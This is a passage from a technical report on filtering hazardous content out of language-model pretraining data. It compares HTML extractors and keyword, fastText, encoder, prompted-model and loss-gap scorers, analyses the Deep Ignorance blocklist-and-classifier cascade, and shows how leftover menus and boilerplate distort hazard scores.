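Extraction damages tables and code blocks most because they don't look like ordinary prose. According to Masaryk University, where jusText was developed, the tool removes tables along with navigation and advertisements. Li and colleagues found that Trafilatura converts tables to Markdown, a simple text format, but sometimes loses cell contents. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes runs columns together.

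To measure the effect, they collected pages with genuine data tables and trained models on a mixture of one-fifth such pages and four-fifths general web text. On WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's version of the pages scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. A model trained without the table pages scored 1.1. Resiliparse's lead held when they presented the test tables in other formats, including Markdown.

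The losses in code were smaller. jusText often drops code blocks because they contain few common words, and Trafilatura tends to remove line breaks and indentation. For the last phase of a model's training, the researchers used mixtures in which a quarter of the text came from web pages containing code. On HumanEval, a programming test, the average across five programming languages was 25.0 with Resiliparse, 24.0 with Trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. Using ordinary web pages instead of the code pages gave 22.5, slightly better than using jusText's version of the code pages. When the researchers trained models from scratch, jusText again scored lowest of the three, but leaving out the code pages worked slightly better than including any version.

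A page may also list a hazardous procedure's quantities in a table. An extractor that drops the table removes some of the hazard by accident. The same extractor would leave a sourdough recipe with its explanation of why a starter needs regular feeding but without the amount of flour to use. Developers shouldn't rely on this, because switching to a better extractor later will bring the table back.

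### Extraction with small language models

A language model can use the meaning of the text as well as its structure. But having one read a page's HTML and write out the article would be slow, and the model might invent text. Dripper and MinerU-HTML, two closely related systems from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, avoid both problems by having a model label blocks of the page instead of writing out the text.

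Dripper divides a page into blocks and makes two matching copies. One keeps the full structure of every block. The other is simplified, which reduces the average page from about 44,600 tokens to 7,000. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block in the simplified copy "main" or "other", and the software prevents it from producing anything else. Dripper then takes the "main" blocks from the full copy, so the output contains only text from the page. The model was trained on 986,000 pages labelled by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

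Liu and colleagues tested extractors on 7,809 pages on which people had marked the main content. They compared the five-word sequences in each output with those in the marked text, and combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

| Extractor | F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, used inside Dripper | 0.910 |
| Dripper | 0.878 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 |
| jusText | 0.478 |

Dripper's lead partly reflects the choice of test. The laboratory wrote the annotation rules for these pages. On an older collection of benchmarks the gap was much smaller, with Dripper scoring 0.816 and Trafilatura 0.783. On forums and other conversations in the new test, Dripper scored 0.85 and Trafilatura 0.58.

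The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Dripper processes 3.08 pages per second on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. At that speed, one A100 would need about 1,000 years to process the 97 billion documents that Reflection AI had after exact deduplication. MinerU-HTML reduces the work by grouping pages that share a template, as most pages on a site do. It runs the model on one page from each group, turns the labels into simple rules and applies those rules to the rest. Ma and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl's 300 billion pages fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model needs to process only 0.4% of them. At Dripper's speed, that would take one A100 about 12 years. However, a wrong label on the chosen page can remove or admit the same part of thousands of other pages.

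MinerU-HTML preserves technical material far better than the older tools, by its developers' measures. It scored 0.91 out of 1 for code, 0.94 for formulas and 0.74 for tables, against 0.13, 0.61 and 0.34 for Trafilatura. Resiliparse scored only 0.02 for tables, even though its tables gave the best training results in the study by Li and colleagues. The table score depends on correct rows and columns, which plain text lacks, and a model can evidently learn from the cell contents without them. A low table score therefore doesn't mean that the information in a hazardous table is gone.

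Models trained on text from the new method averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for Trafilatura's text. The Dripper and MinerU-HTML papers give identical scores, so they appear to describe one experiment and should not count as two confirmations. The annotation rules also matter for a hazard filter because they treat readers' comments and forum discussions as main content, so even a perfect extractor of this kind would pass hazardous comments on to the classifier.

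### Cleaning single lines

Developers can also clean the text after extraction. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) started with FineWeb, whose text had already been extracted with Trafilatura and passed through several filters. They had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents. After they corrected some of the labels, about 14% of lines counted as low quality, including 1% navigation and 2% promotion or spam. They then trained a small classifier to apply the labels to about 15 million documents.

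The classifier's F1 for clean lines was 0.90, but calling every line clean would have scored about 0.93 because 86% of the lines were clean. The results for noise are more informative. The classifier correctly identified 48% of navigation lines, put 26% in other low-quality categories and called 26% clean. It also called a quarter of promotional lines clean. It judged each line without the surrounding text, which makes a menu entry such as "Sourdough starters" hard to tell from a heading.

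Removing lines with a quality score below 0.5 cut the corpus by 8%, and a stricter cut-off of 0.9 cut it by 25%. Small models trained on either version needed about a third fewer training steps to match the best score of models trained on the original corpus on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Henriksson and colleagues did not compare this with deleting the same amount of text at random. Their low-quality categories also include programming code, references and technical specifications, so filtering can remove technical details from a procedure and leave the rest. They note that filtering by line takes much more computing than applying simple rules to whole documents.

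*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can repair lines as well as delete them. A small model reads the document with its lines numbered and issues commands to remove lines, replace a phrase, insert text, or keep or delete the whole document, which an ordinary program then carries out. Because the model writes only the edits, it uses far less computing than it would to rewrite the document.

UltraX removed 8.5% of the tokens in a sample of FineWeb, and the average score of models trained on it rose from 45.1 to 46.1 across ten benchmarks. In a sample of AICC, the corpus that Ma and colleagues built with MinerU-HTML, it removed 33.2% of the tokens and emptied about 13% of the documents. Text from a good extractor evidently still needs cleaning, although some of the emptied documents may have been poor throughout. UltraX also inserts text, so its output can contain words that were never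 on the page.

### When the classifier and the model read different text

Extraction can cause two kinds of error in a hazard filter. The first comes from noise left in the text, which can make the filter remove a harmless page, such as the rose-pruning page with sourdough in its related links, or make a hazardous page look harmless. A later section shows how much this noise changes scores.

The second error is to clean the text for the classifier but train the model on a fuller version. For example, the classifier might give the rye starter page a low score after reading jusText's version, which lacks the table of weights and times. If the training corpus uses Resiliparse's version, the model trains on a table that the classifier never read. Reader comments can reach the model the same way if only the classifier's copy omits them.

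Combining extractors makes it easy to accidentally score one version of a page's text and train on another. Li and colleagues identified pages by their crawl records and kept one version of each. A developer who attached hazard scores to those records could score the text from Trafilatura, then train on the text from Resiliparse, and couldn't tell from the record that the two differ.

MinerU-HTML has a similar gap between its two copies. To save computing, the simplified copy may include only the first 200 characters of a long paragraph, while the output includes all of it. This is harmless for the system's own purpose, since those characters are usually enough to show that a paragraph belongs to an article, but they are not enough to show that it is safe. In a travel diary, the first 200 characters of a paragraph might describe the weather in Lisbon and the rest might explain how to revive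 a starter.

It is safest to run the hazard classifier on the exact text that will go into training, after all extraction, line cleaning and rewriting. If the classifier works better on a cleaner copy, the developer can train on that copy too, or score the removed parts separately. To catch any later change, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of each text when the classifier scores it and check it again just before training. The developer also needs to extract the labelled test pages again whenever the extractor changes, because recall measured on the old text may not hold for the new text.

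## Scoring pages with keyword lists and trained classifiers

After fixing the exact text of each page, the developer scores it. The scorers that use the least compute count words, and those that use the most run a large language model on every page. A corpus has billions of pages, so developers often combine the two in a cascade, running a low-compute filter on every page and a more compute-intensive one only on the pages the first flags.

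### Counting listed words

A keyword scorer counts how many terms from a blocklist appear on a page. Suppose the sourdough developer lists "sourdough starter", "levain", "rye starter" and "bulk fermentation". The how-to guide would contain several of these, but a bakery's price list might contain all four without including any instructions. A page that describes keeping a jar of flour and water on the counter and pouring half away each morning contains none of the terms, even though it gives most of the method.

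Longer pages have more chances to include a listed term, so Chen and colleagues used density, the number of mentions of listed names divided by page length. A 600-word guide with 12 mentions has a density of 2 per 100 words. A 3,000-word travel diary with six mentions, all in its paragraph on reviving a starter, has a density of 0.2 per 100 words. A 20-word photo caption with one mention has a density of 5 per 100 words. Any density threshold low enough to flag the diary also flags the caption.

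### Averaging word vectors

fastText replaces the list with weights that it learns from labelled pages. It stores a vector, a row of perhaps 100 numbers, for each word. To score a page it averages the vectors of all the words and feeds the average into a simple formula. The effect is that each word contributes a fixed amount *c*, positive or negative, and the page's total is the average contribution plus a constant *b*:

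z = b + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N, and score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Because of the averaging, a short passage can have little effect on a long page's score. Suppose *b* is 0 and the travel diary has 1,200 words. The 60 words that give the complete method for reviving a starter contribute +4 each on average, and the other 1,140 contribute −2 each. On its own, the passage would score 0.98. For the whole diary, z is (240 − 2,280) ÷ 1,200 = −1.7, which gives a score of 0.15. Without the passage, the diary would score 0.12.

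Most versions also store vectors for pairs of neighbouring words, which helps distinguish "rye starter" from "starter motor". Word order over longer stretches has no effect.

The advantage of fastText is speed. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) timed two classifiers on 100 billion tokens of web text. fastText took 30 minutes, while a version of BERT, a neural network with 110 million parameters, took 1,290 minutes, or 43 times as long.

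A basic fastText classifier can miss most of the pages it is meant to find. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, one found only a quarter of the programming pages, though the researchers had left out known ways of raising recall, such as training in repeated rounds. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, reports two fastText quality classifiers that labelled most pages correctly on Common Crawl's ready-made text but had an F1 of 0, because they did not correctly identify a single high-quality page. A hazard filter with high accuracy could likewise miss every hazardous page.

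### Reading words in context

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns a text into numbers instead of continuing it. An encoder learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), which introduces the newer encoder ModernBERT, includes an example where the model fills a gap with "Paris". To make a scorer, a developer adds a final layer that outputs a single number and fine-tunes the whole model, which means training it further on labelled pages.

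An encoder represents each word differently depending on the words around it, so it can learn to separate a page that sells starters from one that explains how to feed them. But it learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of training examples. If every hazardous example is a scientific paper, it may score scientific prose high and a forum post containing the same method low.

A prompted language model needs a written definition instead of thousands of labelled examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B a list of hazardous categories and asked it to label each document 1 or 0, answering 1 in borderline cases. For a finer score, a developer can use the probability that the model assigns to "1".

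Labelling a whole corpus with a large model takes too much compute. Reading text takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 500 billion tokens of web text in *Deep Ignorance*, that comes to 7 × 10²² operations. Training the paper's own model took 3.14 × 10²², less than half as many. Developers therefore tend to train a small classifier on labels from a large one.

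### Comparing two models' predictions

Another method relies on how well a language model predicts a page, which is measured by the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the page's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one specialised in hazardous CBRN text, and flagged pages that the specialised model predicted significantly better.

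They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If an ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on the rye starter article and a model specialised in sourdough has 12, the loss gap is ln(20 ÷ 12), or 0.51. On a news report about a flood, both might have a perplexity of 18, giving a gap of 0.

They made the specialised model in two ways, by fine-tuning on hazardous documents and by placing such documents in the prompt. Either way, the developer has to run two predictions for every page and keep a collection of hazardous documents secure. With fine-tuning, the developer also has to secure a hazardous model. The gap between the two predictions also reflects style, because a model fine-tuned on laboratory protocols will predict harmless protocols better too.

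| Scorer | Cost | Likely misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count | Lowest: text matching on ordinary processors | Methods in plain language, misspellings, new names | Long pages, catalogues |
| Density of listed names | Almost the same | A hazardous paragraph in a long page | Captions, glossaries |
| fastText | About 30 minutes per 100 billion tokens | A hazardous paragraph in a long page | Textbooks with the same vocabulary |
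| Fine-tuned encoder | About 43 times fastText, at 110 million parameters | Kinds of writing absent from its training examples | Harmless text that resembles the hazardous examples |
| Prompted large model | Can exceed the cost of training the filtered model | Hazards that the written definition leaves out | Borderline pages, if the prompt favours flagging |
| Loss gap | Two predictions per page, usually with large models | Hazards unlike the specialised model's examples | Harmless text in the same style |

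The methods in the table that use less compute also make good first stages, since a later stage can correct their false alarms, though not their misses.

### A blocklist drawn from research papers

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is the most fully documented multi-stage filter for hazardous content. It applies a blocklist first and a fine-tuned ModernBERT second, and it targets the proxy knowledge about biological threats that WMDP tests. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which O'Brien and colleagues used as their initial labelled examples.

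Llama 3.3 70B processed 15,231 of the proxy papers and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in general text. Llama was then prompted to assess whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Terms that were too common in general biology were also dropped, leaving a final list of 6,178 terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences.

That 40% rule is fairly loose, because a term could stay on the list even if most of its occurrences came from general biology. The researchers published a random sample of 100 terms, which includes "bioinformatics" and the name of a standard laboratory enzyme. In the extraction prompt, they told Llama to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but the sample includes the plural "coronaviruses".

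Requiring two terms partly offsets this, since a page that mentions only one listed term in passing goes through unchecked. Even so, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining set, or about 35 million.

### What the 98% recall measures

The researchers tested the blocklist on documents that they had held back when building it:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
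|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The recall is high partly because of how the test was built. Three-quarters of the proxy documents in the first set are papers that a language model rewrote as articles, lectures or exams. The prompts for the articles and lectures told the model to keep all technical terminology, so most of the blocklist's terms would have survived. The test shows that the blocklist finds scientific writing and close adaptations of it, but gives little information about whether it would find a forum post that explains the same thing in everyday words.

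Nobody measured how many hazardous web pages the blocklist let through. The second row can't show this, because the researchers took its web pages from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist found about 9,588 of the 9,782 proxy documents in the first set (98.02% recall) and about 10,616 of the 10,809 in the second (98.21%). The difference of about 1,028 is consistent with the blocklist finding all 1,027 proxy web pages added to the second set. Recall therefore rose slightly only because the new pages were certain to count as found.

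Precision depends heavily on the mix of documents. In the first set, 43% of the documents held proxy knowledge, and the figures imply that the blocklist flagged roughly half of the harmless ones. Hazards are far rarer on real web pages. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages and found proxy knowledge in only 11%. If those labels are right and the sample was typical, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11%, well below either figure in the table. About 1% of all the documents (11% of 8.42%) would then be correctly flagged, and about 7.5% would be false positives.

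### Training the second stage

The second stage exists to clear those harmless pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large on 198,184 documents:

| Source | With proxy knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other expert-sorted texts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

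The original papers alone would have given the classifier almost no examples of how hazardous knowledge appears outside journals. The rewritten papers add other forms of writing, and the web pages add the kind of text the classifier would have to judge. The harmless examples also include texts on cybersecurity, law, economics and physics. The researchers kept all versions of a paper in the same data split so that the test set would not contain a rewrite of a training paper.

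The web examples all come from pages with at least two blocklisted terms. That suits a classifier that runs only on pages the blocklist has flagged, but a developer who ran it on every page would be applying it to many kinds of text absent from its training data. The classifier was also trained only on English, which the researchers suspect explains some false alarms on translation exercises.

### Long documents and chunks

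ModernBERT can read up to 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks, scored each one, and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This works much better than averaging for the travel diary, because if one chunk scores 0.9 and 19 others score 0.01, the average is only about 0.05.

However, each additional chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a harmless chunk has a 0.5% chance of scoring above the threshold, and that the chunks are independent. A harmless page of 20 chunks then has a 9.5% chance of removal (1 − 0.995²⁰), 19 times the rate for a single chunk.

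Chunks of one document are not fully independent because they share a subject and a style. A harmless virology textbook may set off several false alarms while a cookbook sets off none. This correlation brings the average false-alarm rate for long documents below 9.5%, but concentrates the errors in subjects close to the hazard.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the effect on ordinary web pages was probably small. The pretraining documents averaged about 1,200 tokens, so most would have fitted in one 8,192-token chunk, and only a book-length document would fill 20. With a classifier that reads about 1,000 tokens at a time, such as HarmFormer, a long report would fill 20 chunks.

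A developer could require a higher score to flag chunks of long documents. To hold the false-positive rate for a 20-chunk page at 0.5%, the rate per chunk would have to fall to about 0.025%. The filter would then miss more hazardous passages in long documents, which are the most likely to contain a passage unrelated to their main subject. Dividing a document into chunks can also split a procedure across two chunks, neither of which scores highly. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap reduces this problem but increases the amount of text to score.

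### A threshold of 0.0105

The classifier gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the annealing set. Annealing is a shorter last phase of pretraining on selected text, in this case 50 billion tokens, half from the web and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. They also tried a threshold of 0.5:

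| Filter | Main pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | No figure given | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed about 11% of the pretraining documents that reached it, the same proportion that Llama had labelled as proxy knowledge. At a threshold of 0.0105, it removed more than half of the annealing documents that reached it, including many that it scored as very unlikely to be hazardous.

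The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their random samples of removed documents include virology papers of the kind the filter was meant to find, but also an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software.

The threshold of 0.0105 is specific to this classifier. Gowtham and colleagues, for example, combined two fastText classifiers for text quality and used thresholds of 0.025 for one and 0.76 for the other. A threshold copied from another project is therefore meaningless unless it is used with the same classifier.

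Setting the threshold by the share of text removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is common when nobody knows the true number of hazards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazard. They ranked documents by a classifier's medical score and removed the highest-scoring ones until these made up 20% of all tokens. In their tests, they counted documents as medical only if they scored above the cut-off for the top 5%. The wide margin gives some protection against ranking errors, but it also removes a lot of text that they would not have counted as medical. The share removed doesn't measure recall, because a filter can delete 5% of a corpus and still miss most of the hazards in it.

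### The missing accuracy figures

O'Brien and colleagues had 30,330 labelled test documents but published recall and precision only for the blocklist. Neither the original *Deep Ignorance* paper nor its 2026 conference version gives these figures for the ModernBERT classifier. The researchers say it outperformed two older encoders but do not report the scores. They did not measure either stage on the real pretraining or annealing data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. Instead, they inferred from the low WMDP scores of models trained on the filtered text that recall was high enough.

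That inference is reasonable for the knowledge WMDP covers, but it can't identify the pages the classifier wrongly cleared. Those pages mattered more than usual in this experiment because they could also have entered the training data as replacements. To keep the amount of scientific text steady, the researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

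A classifier can have a good average score and still perform poorly on some categories. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical web text, a classifier sorted 10,000 held-out documents by subject with an average precision and recall of 0.75. Its recall was 0.80 for patient education, which had 1,984 documents, but 0.54 for clinical guidelines and zero for a category with only 22 documents. A hazard classifier could similarly perform poorly on rare kinds of documents, such as translated forum posts.

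### How errors add up in a cascade

If a cascade removes a page only when both stages flag it, the overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second's recall on the pages it receives. If the blocklist has a recall of 0.98 and the classifier 0.90 (an invented figure, since the real one is unknown), the overall recall is 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88. Out of 1,000 hazardous pages, the blocklist would miss 20 and the classifier another 98, leaving 118 in the corpus.

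A better classifier could recover the 98 pages the current classifier missed, but not the 20 the blocklist missed. If the blocklist's recall on ordinary web pages were 0.80, total recall would be only 0.72 with the same classifier and 0.80 with a perfect one.

The filter could instead run both stages on every page and remove anything that either one flags. If their errors were independent, only 0.02 × 0.10 of the hazards would get past both, for a recall of 0.998. But the filter would also remove every false positive from both stages. With the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, it would remove at least the 8.42% of documents that the blocklist flags.

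A cascade saves work only if the first stage ranks pages well. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a case where it did not. The task was to find overlays, such as pop-up notices, in images of 2,364 web pages. The researchers put a cheap detector in front of their main model and varied its threshold:

| Pages passed to the main model | Overlays that survive the first stage |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
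| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |

In *WebOverlay*, halving the main model's work would have meant missing about a third of the overlays. The paper recommends running the main model on every page when a missed overlay would do damage. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist appears to do much better, sending on under a tenth of the documents at 98% recall, but the share sent on was measured on web documents and the recall mostly on scientific papers. A hazard filter needs both measured on the same pages, as *WebOverlay* did.

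*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a more successful example, though the goal was to find useful factual documents rather than remove dangerous ones. The developers trained two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same labels. The two had similar overall scores but ranked documents very differently, and the smaller one rejected valuable documents that the larger one rated above 0.8. The developers then built a cascade with high recall in its early stages. It kept about 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every document. Overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a first stage, since two classifiers with the same score can miss different documents.

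### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computation for the most expensive version of their filter, with both stages applied to all the training data:

| Job | Operations | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Rewriting papers | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Scoring flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
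| Scoring flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

Using the blocklist alone on the main pretraining set, and both stages only for annealing, reduced the total from 0.83% to 0.61%. More than two-thirds of the 0.83% went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer could reuse for another model. The estimate leaves out the blocklist's text matching, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the main filtering run used no large language model.

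Measured in processor time, filtering took 18% as much as training one model, rather than 0.83%. The filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. Part of the difference may be time the processors spent waiting for text, so a better-organised run could probably narrow it.

Scoring the flagged documents took 0.25% of the training compute. Scaling that up, scoring every document without the blocklist would take about 3%, and probably less, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms and so be flagged. For a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.3%. At that size the blocklist saves very little compute, and any hazardous document it misses never reaches the classifier. A developer who dropped the blocklist would need to retrain the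 classifier on ordinary pages and choose a new threshold, since a threshold as low as 0.0105 could produce many more false alarms among the nine-tenths of documents that the blocklist used to let through.

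## How leftover menus, boilerplate and advertising change a page's score

Page noise left after extraction distorts the scores described in the previous section, mainly through dilution, false triggers, truncation and templates shared across a site.

### How much of a page is noise

Gibson, Punera and Tomkins (2005), in *The Volume and Evolution of Web Page Templates*, measured how much text websites repeat from page to page. They picked 200 sites at random from a large crawl, sampled about 200 pages from each and looked for material that recurred within a site. About half of the text was repeated template material (53% by one method, 46% by another). In small samples of each type of site, the first method put the share at 12% for 5 news sites, 35% for 14 reference sites such as academic and government ones, and 64% for 14 community sites.

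Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a newer, similar estimate in *ReScraper*. They trained a small language model to extract and clean web pages in one step. On about 5,000 test pages, the model removed 58% of the tokens as outside the main content.

Those figures describe pages before extraction, which removes some of the noise but leaves a fair amount. On the pages that ReScraper kept, its text was typically three-quarters as long as Resiliparse's, so ReScraper would delete about a quarter of a typical Resiliparse page. FineWeb is cleaner, with menus, promotion, legal notices and contact details making up about 5% of lines in the sample that Henriksson and colleagues labelled.

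Extraction quality also varies by subject. On test pages from Liu and colleagues, Trafilatura scored 0.77 for politics and 0.50 for fashion. A low score can mean lost article text or leftover noise. In both cases, a hazard filter will probably make more errors in some subjects than in others.

### Dilution

Suppose the article on feeding a rye starter has 300 words, including 12 terms from the blocklist, so its density is 4%. If the extracted text also has 900 words of menus and footers with no listed terms, the density falls to 12 ÷ 1,200, or 1%. A filter with a threshold of 2% would remove the clean version of the page and keep the noisy one, although both contain the complete method.

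If the noise contains no listed terms, the density of the whole text is the article's density multiplied by the article's share of the words. On a typical Resiliparse page, where a quarter of the text is noise, a density of 4% would fall only to 3%. With 58% noise, as in unextracted text, it would fall to 1.7%. The example above is a bad case, which is most likely to occur with a short article in a WET file.

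Other scorers that average over a page have the same weakness. Suppose the article's words contribute an average of +2 each to a fastText score, with no constant term. The article alone scores 0.88. If the 900 menu words contribute nothing, the page scores 0.62, and if they contribute −1 each, it scores 0.44. Comparing two models' predictions also involves averaging over the page. If the average gap is 0.51 on the article and 0 on the noise, and noise makes up three-quarters of the tokens, the page's average gap is 0.13.

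A developer has to measure how much leftover menus, boilerplate and advertising change a page's score. An encoder such as ModernBERT doesn't simply average its input, so no formula gives the size of the change.

Dilution by menus, boilerplate and advertising mostly lowers the filter's recall. It can also keep some harmless pages, such as a bakery's price list, in the corpus by pulling their scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes up for the average drop in scores, but the filter then removes more clean pages that mention the subject only in passing.

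### False triggers

Suppose a lifestyle site has a page on knitting socks, with a sidebar of headlines from the rest of the site. The headlines include "Five sourdough starters compared" and "What is a levain?" The page has no information about sourdough, but it contains two listed terms, which is enough to send it to the classifier under the rule in *Deep Ignorance*.

A blocklist that flags pages containing two particular terms can flag a page about socks because the terms appear in separate sidebar headlines. If a classifier then checks the page and clears it, the false match only uses some extra computation, but if the developer uses the blocklist alone, the corpus loses the page. Requiring the two terms to appear close together wouldn't help much, because sidebar headlines are next to each other.

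Keyword counts are the most prone to false triggers, because noise can add listed terms to a page but never remove them. Keyword density is safer on long pages. If the knitting page has 800 words, the two listed terms in its sidebar give it a density of 0.25%, well below a 2% threshold. On a 60-word page, the same sidebar would give a density of 3.3%, which is above the threshold.

A stray headline can also affect how a language model applies a written definition. When Wettig and colleagues used a model to assign topics to pages, they instructed it to avoid shortcuts such as word overlap between the page and the topic descriptions. A developer could add a similar warning to a hazard prompt, with an instruction to ignore menus and related links, but should test on noisy pages whether the warning works.

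In the worst case, the filter receives only noise. Yu and colleagues show a news page from which Resiliparse extracted a list of trending headlines, including one about coconut oil, instead of the article about water supplies in Africa. A filter would score only the headlines, so if the training text comes from a better extractor, the article could be included without having been scored.

### Truncation

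Some classifiers process only the start of a page. If a page opens with 700 tokens of menus, only 324 tokens of the article fit in a 1,024-token window like HarmFormer's. A 512-token window would hold only menus, so the classifier would give the page the same score whatever the article contained.

How often this happens depends on where the noise is. Of the words that ReScraper's extraction step removed, 31% came before the article, 58% came after it and the rest were in the middle. Noise after the article doesn't displace any of it from a window that starts at the top of the page. The step removed 58% of all the text, so noise before the article made up about 18% of the total. At that rate, 700 tokens of opening menus would be typical only of a page of nearly 4,000 tokens. Some shorter pages have long menus, but truncation is probably a smaller problem than the total amount of noise suggests.

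Truncation lowers recall when it cuts off a hazardous passage. It can also lower precision, because a misleading headline at the top of a page has more influence on the score when truncation removes the article below it.

Scoring every chunk of a page ensures that the classifier reads the whole article, but menus can still split the article across chunks. A 900-token article would fit in one 1,024-token chunk. If 700 tokens of menus come first, the first chunk has 324 tokens of the article and the second has 576, so the feeding steps may be in one chunk and the quantities in the other. The 8,192-token window in *Deep Ignorance* makes both truncation and splitting much rarer.

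### Shared templates

Suppose the lifestyle site has 5,000 pages, all with the same sidebar. If the sidebar causes the filter to wrongly flag one page, it will probably do the same on most of the others. Say the filter flags 20,000 pages in the corpus, of which 12,000 are hazardous and 5,000 are from this site. Its precision is 60%, but would be 80% without the sidebar.

Boilerplate can also lower recall. If a developer wants to remove baking knowledge, a long footer on every page of a baking site could lower the scores of all its how-to guides below the threshold. The model would then train on one of the best collections of that knowledge.

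Deduplication doesn't reliably solve the problem of leftover boilerplate, because pages that share a template contain different articles. The early paper *Template Detection via Data Mining and its Applications* warned that such pages skew search and data mining and reduce precision.

These errors tend to stay within one site. Gibson and colleagues found about 3,000 distinct pieces of template text on the sites they classified, and only three appeared on more than one site. One of the three was part of a notice that a page had moved, and another was part of an error message.

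Templates can repeat an error from any scorer. The other three mechanisms depend more on the method:

| Scorer | Dilution | False triggers | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count | None | Strong | None |
| Density of listed names | In proportion to the noise | Strong on short pages | None |
| fastText | In proportion to the noise | Weak, unless training linked menu words to the hazard | None |
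| Fine-tuned encoder | Likely, but needs measuring | Possible | Yes, if it reads one short window |
| Prompted large model | Possible on long, noisy pages | Possible | Only if the developer cuts the page |
| Loss gap | In proportion to the noise | Usually weak | Only if the developer cuts the page |

### A test that changed one format property at a time

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of crawler tarpits, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how page format affects filtering. Tarpits are programs that trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Pages from one tarpit on a blogger's website passed the FineWeb and C4 filters unusually often. To separate the effect of format from that of wording, the researchers rebuilt the format and filled it with text from a simple word-sequence generator trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose.

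They then changed one property at a time and ran the pages through reproductions of three pipelines. The original format had five links per page. The figures are the share of pages that survived:

| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links per page | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
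| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

The extra links made no difference under FineWeb because its extractor, Trafilatura, discarded the list as navigation. The C4 pipeline keeps all visible text, including links, and the share of pages that survived it fell by about two-fifths. DCLM's survival rate was already zero without the extra links because its quality classifier rejected every page in the original format.

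The C4 column also includes false rejections caused by the main text, not by noise. C4's list of blocked words rejected about half the pages because they discussed sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

The test used quality filters, not hazard filters, on pages containing generated nonsense, so it can't show how many hazardous pages a CBRN filter would miss. But it shows that adding links to a page can change a filter's decision even when the article stays the same, and that a good extractor can prevent this.

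Zhang and colleagues also measured dilution on pages from another tarpit, Nepenthes. A filter that rejects text a language model predicts poorly passed 68.1% of one set of pages with the HTML tags left in and 1.2% with them removed. The tags are very predictable, so they raised the average predictability of text that was otherwise close to gibberish. Tags could also skew a hazard scorer that averages a model's predictions, though well-extracted text should contain few of them.

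### When a classifier learns the menus

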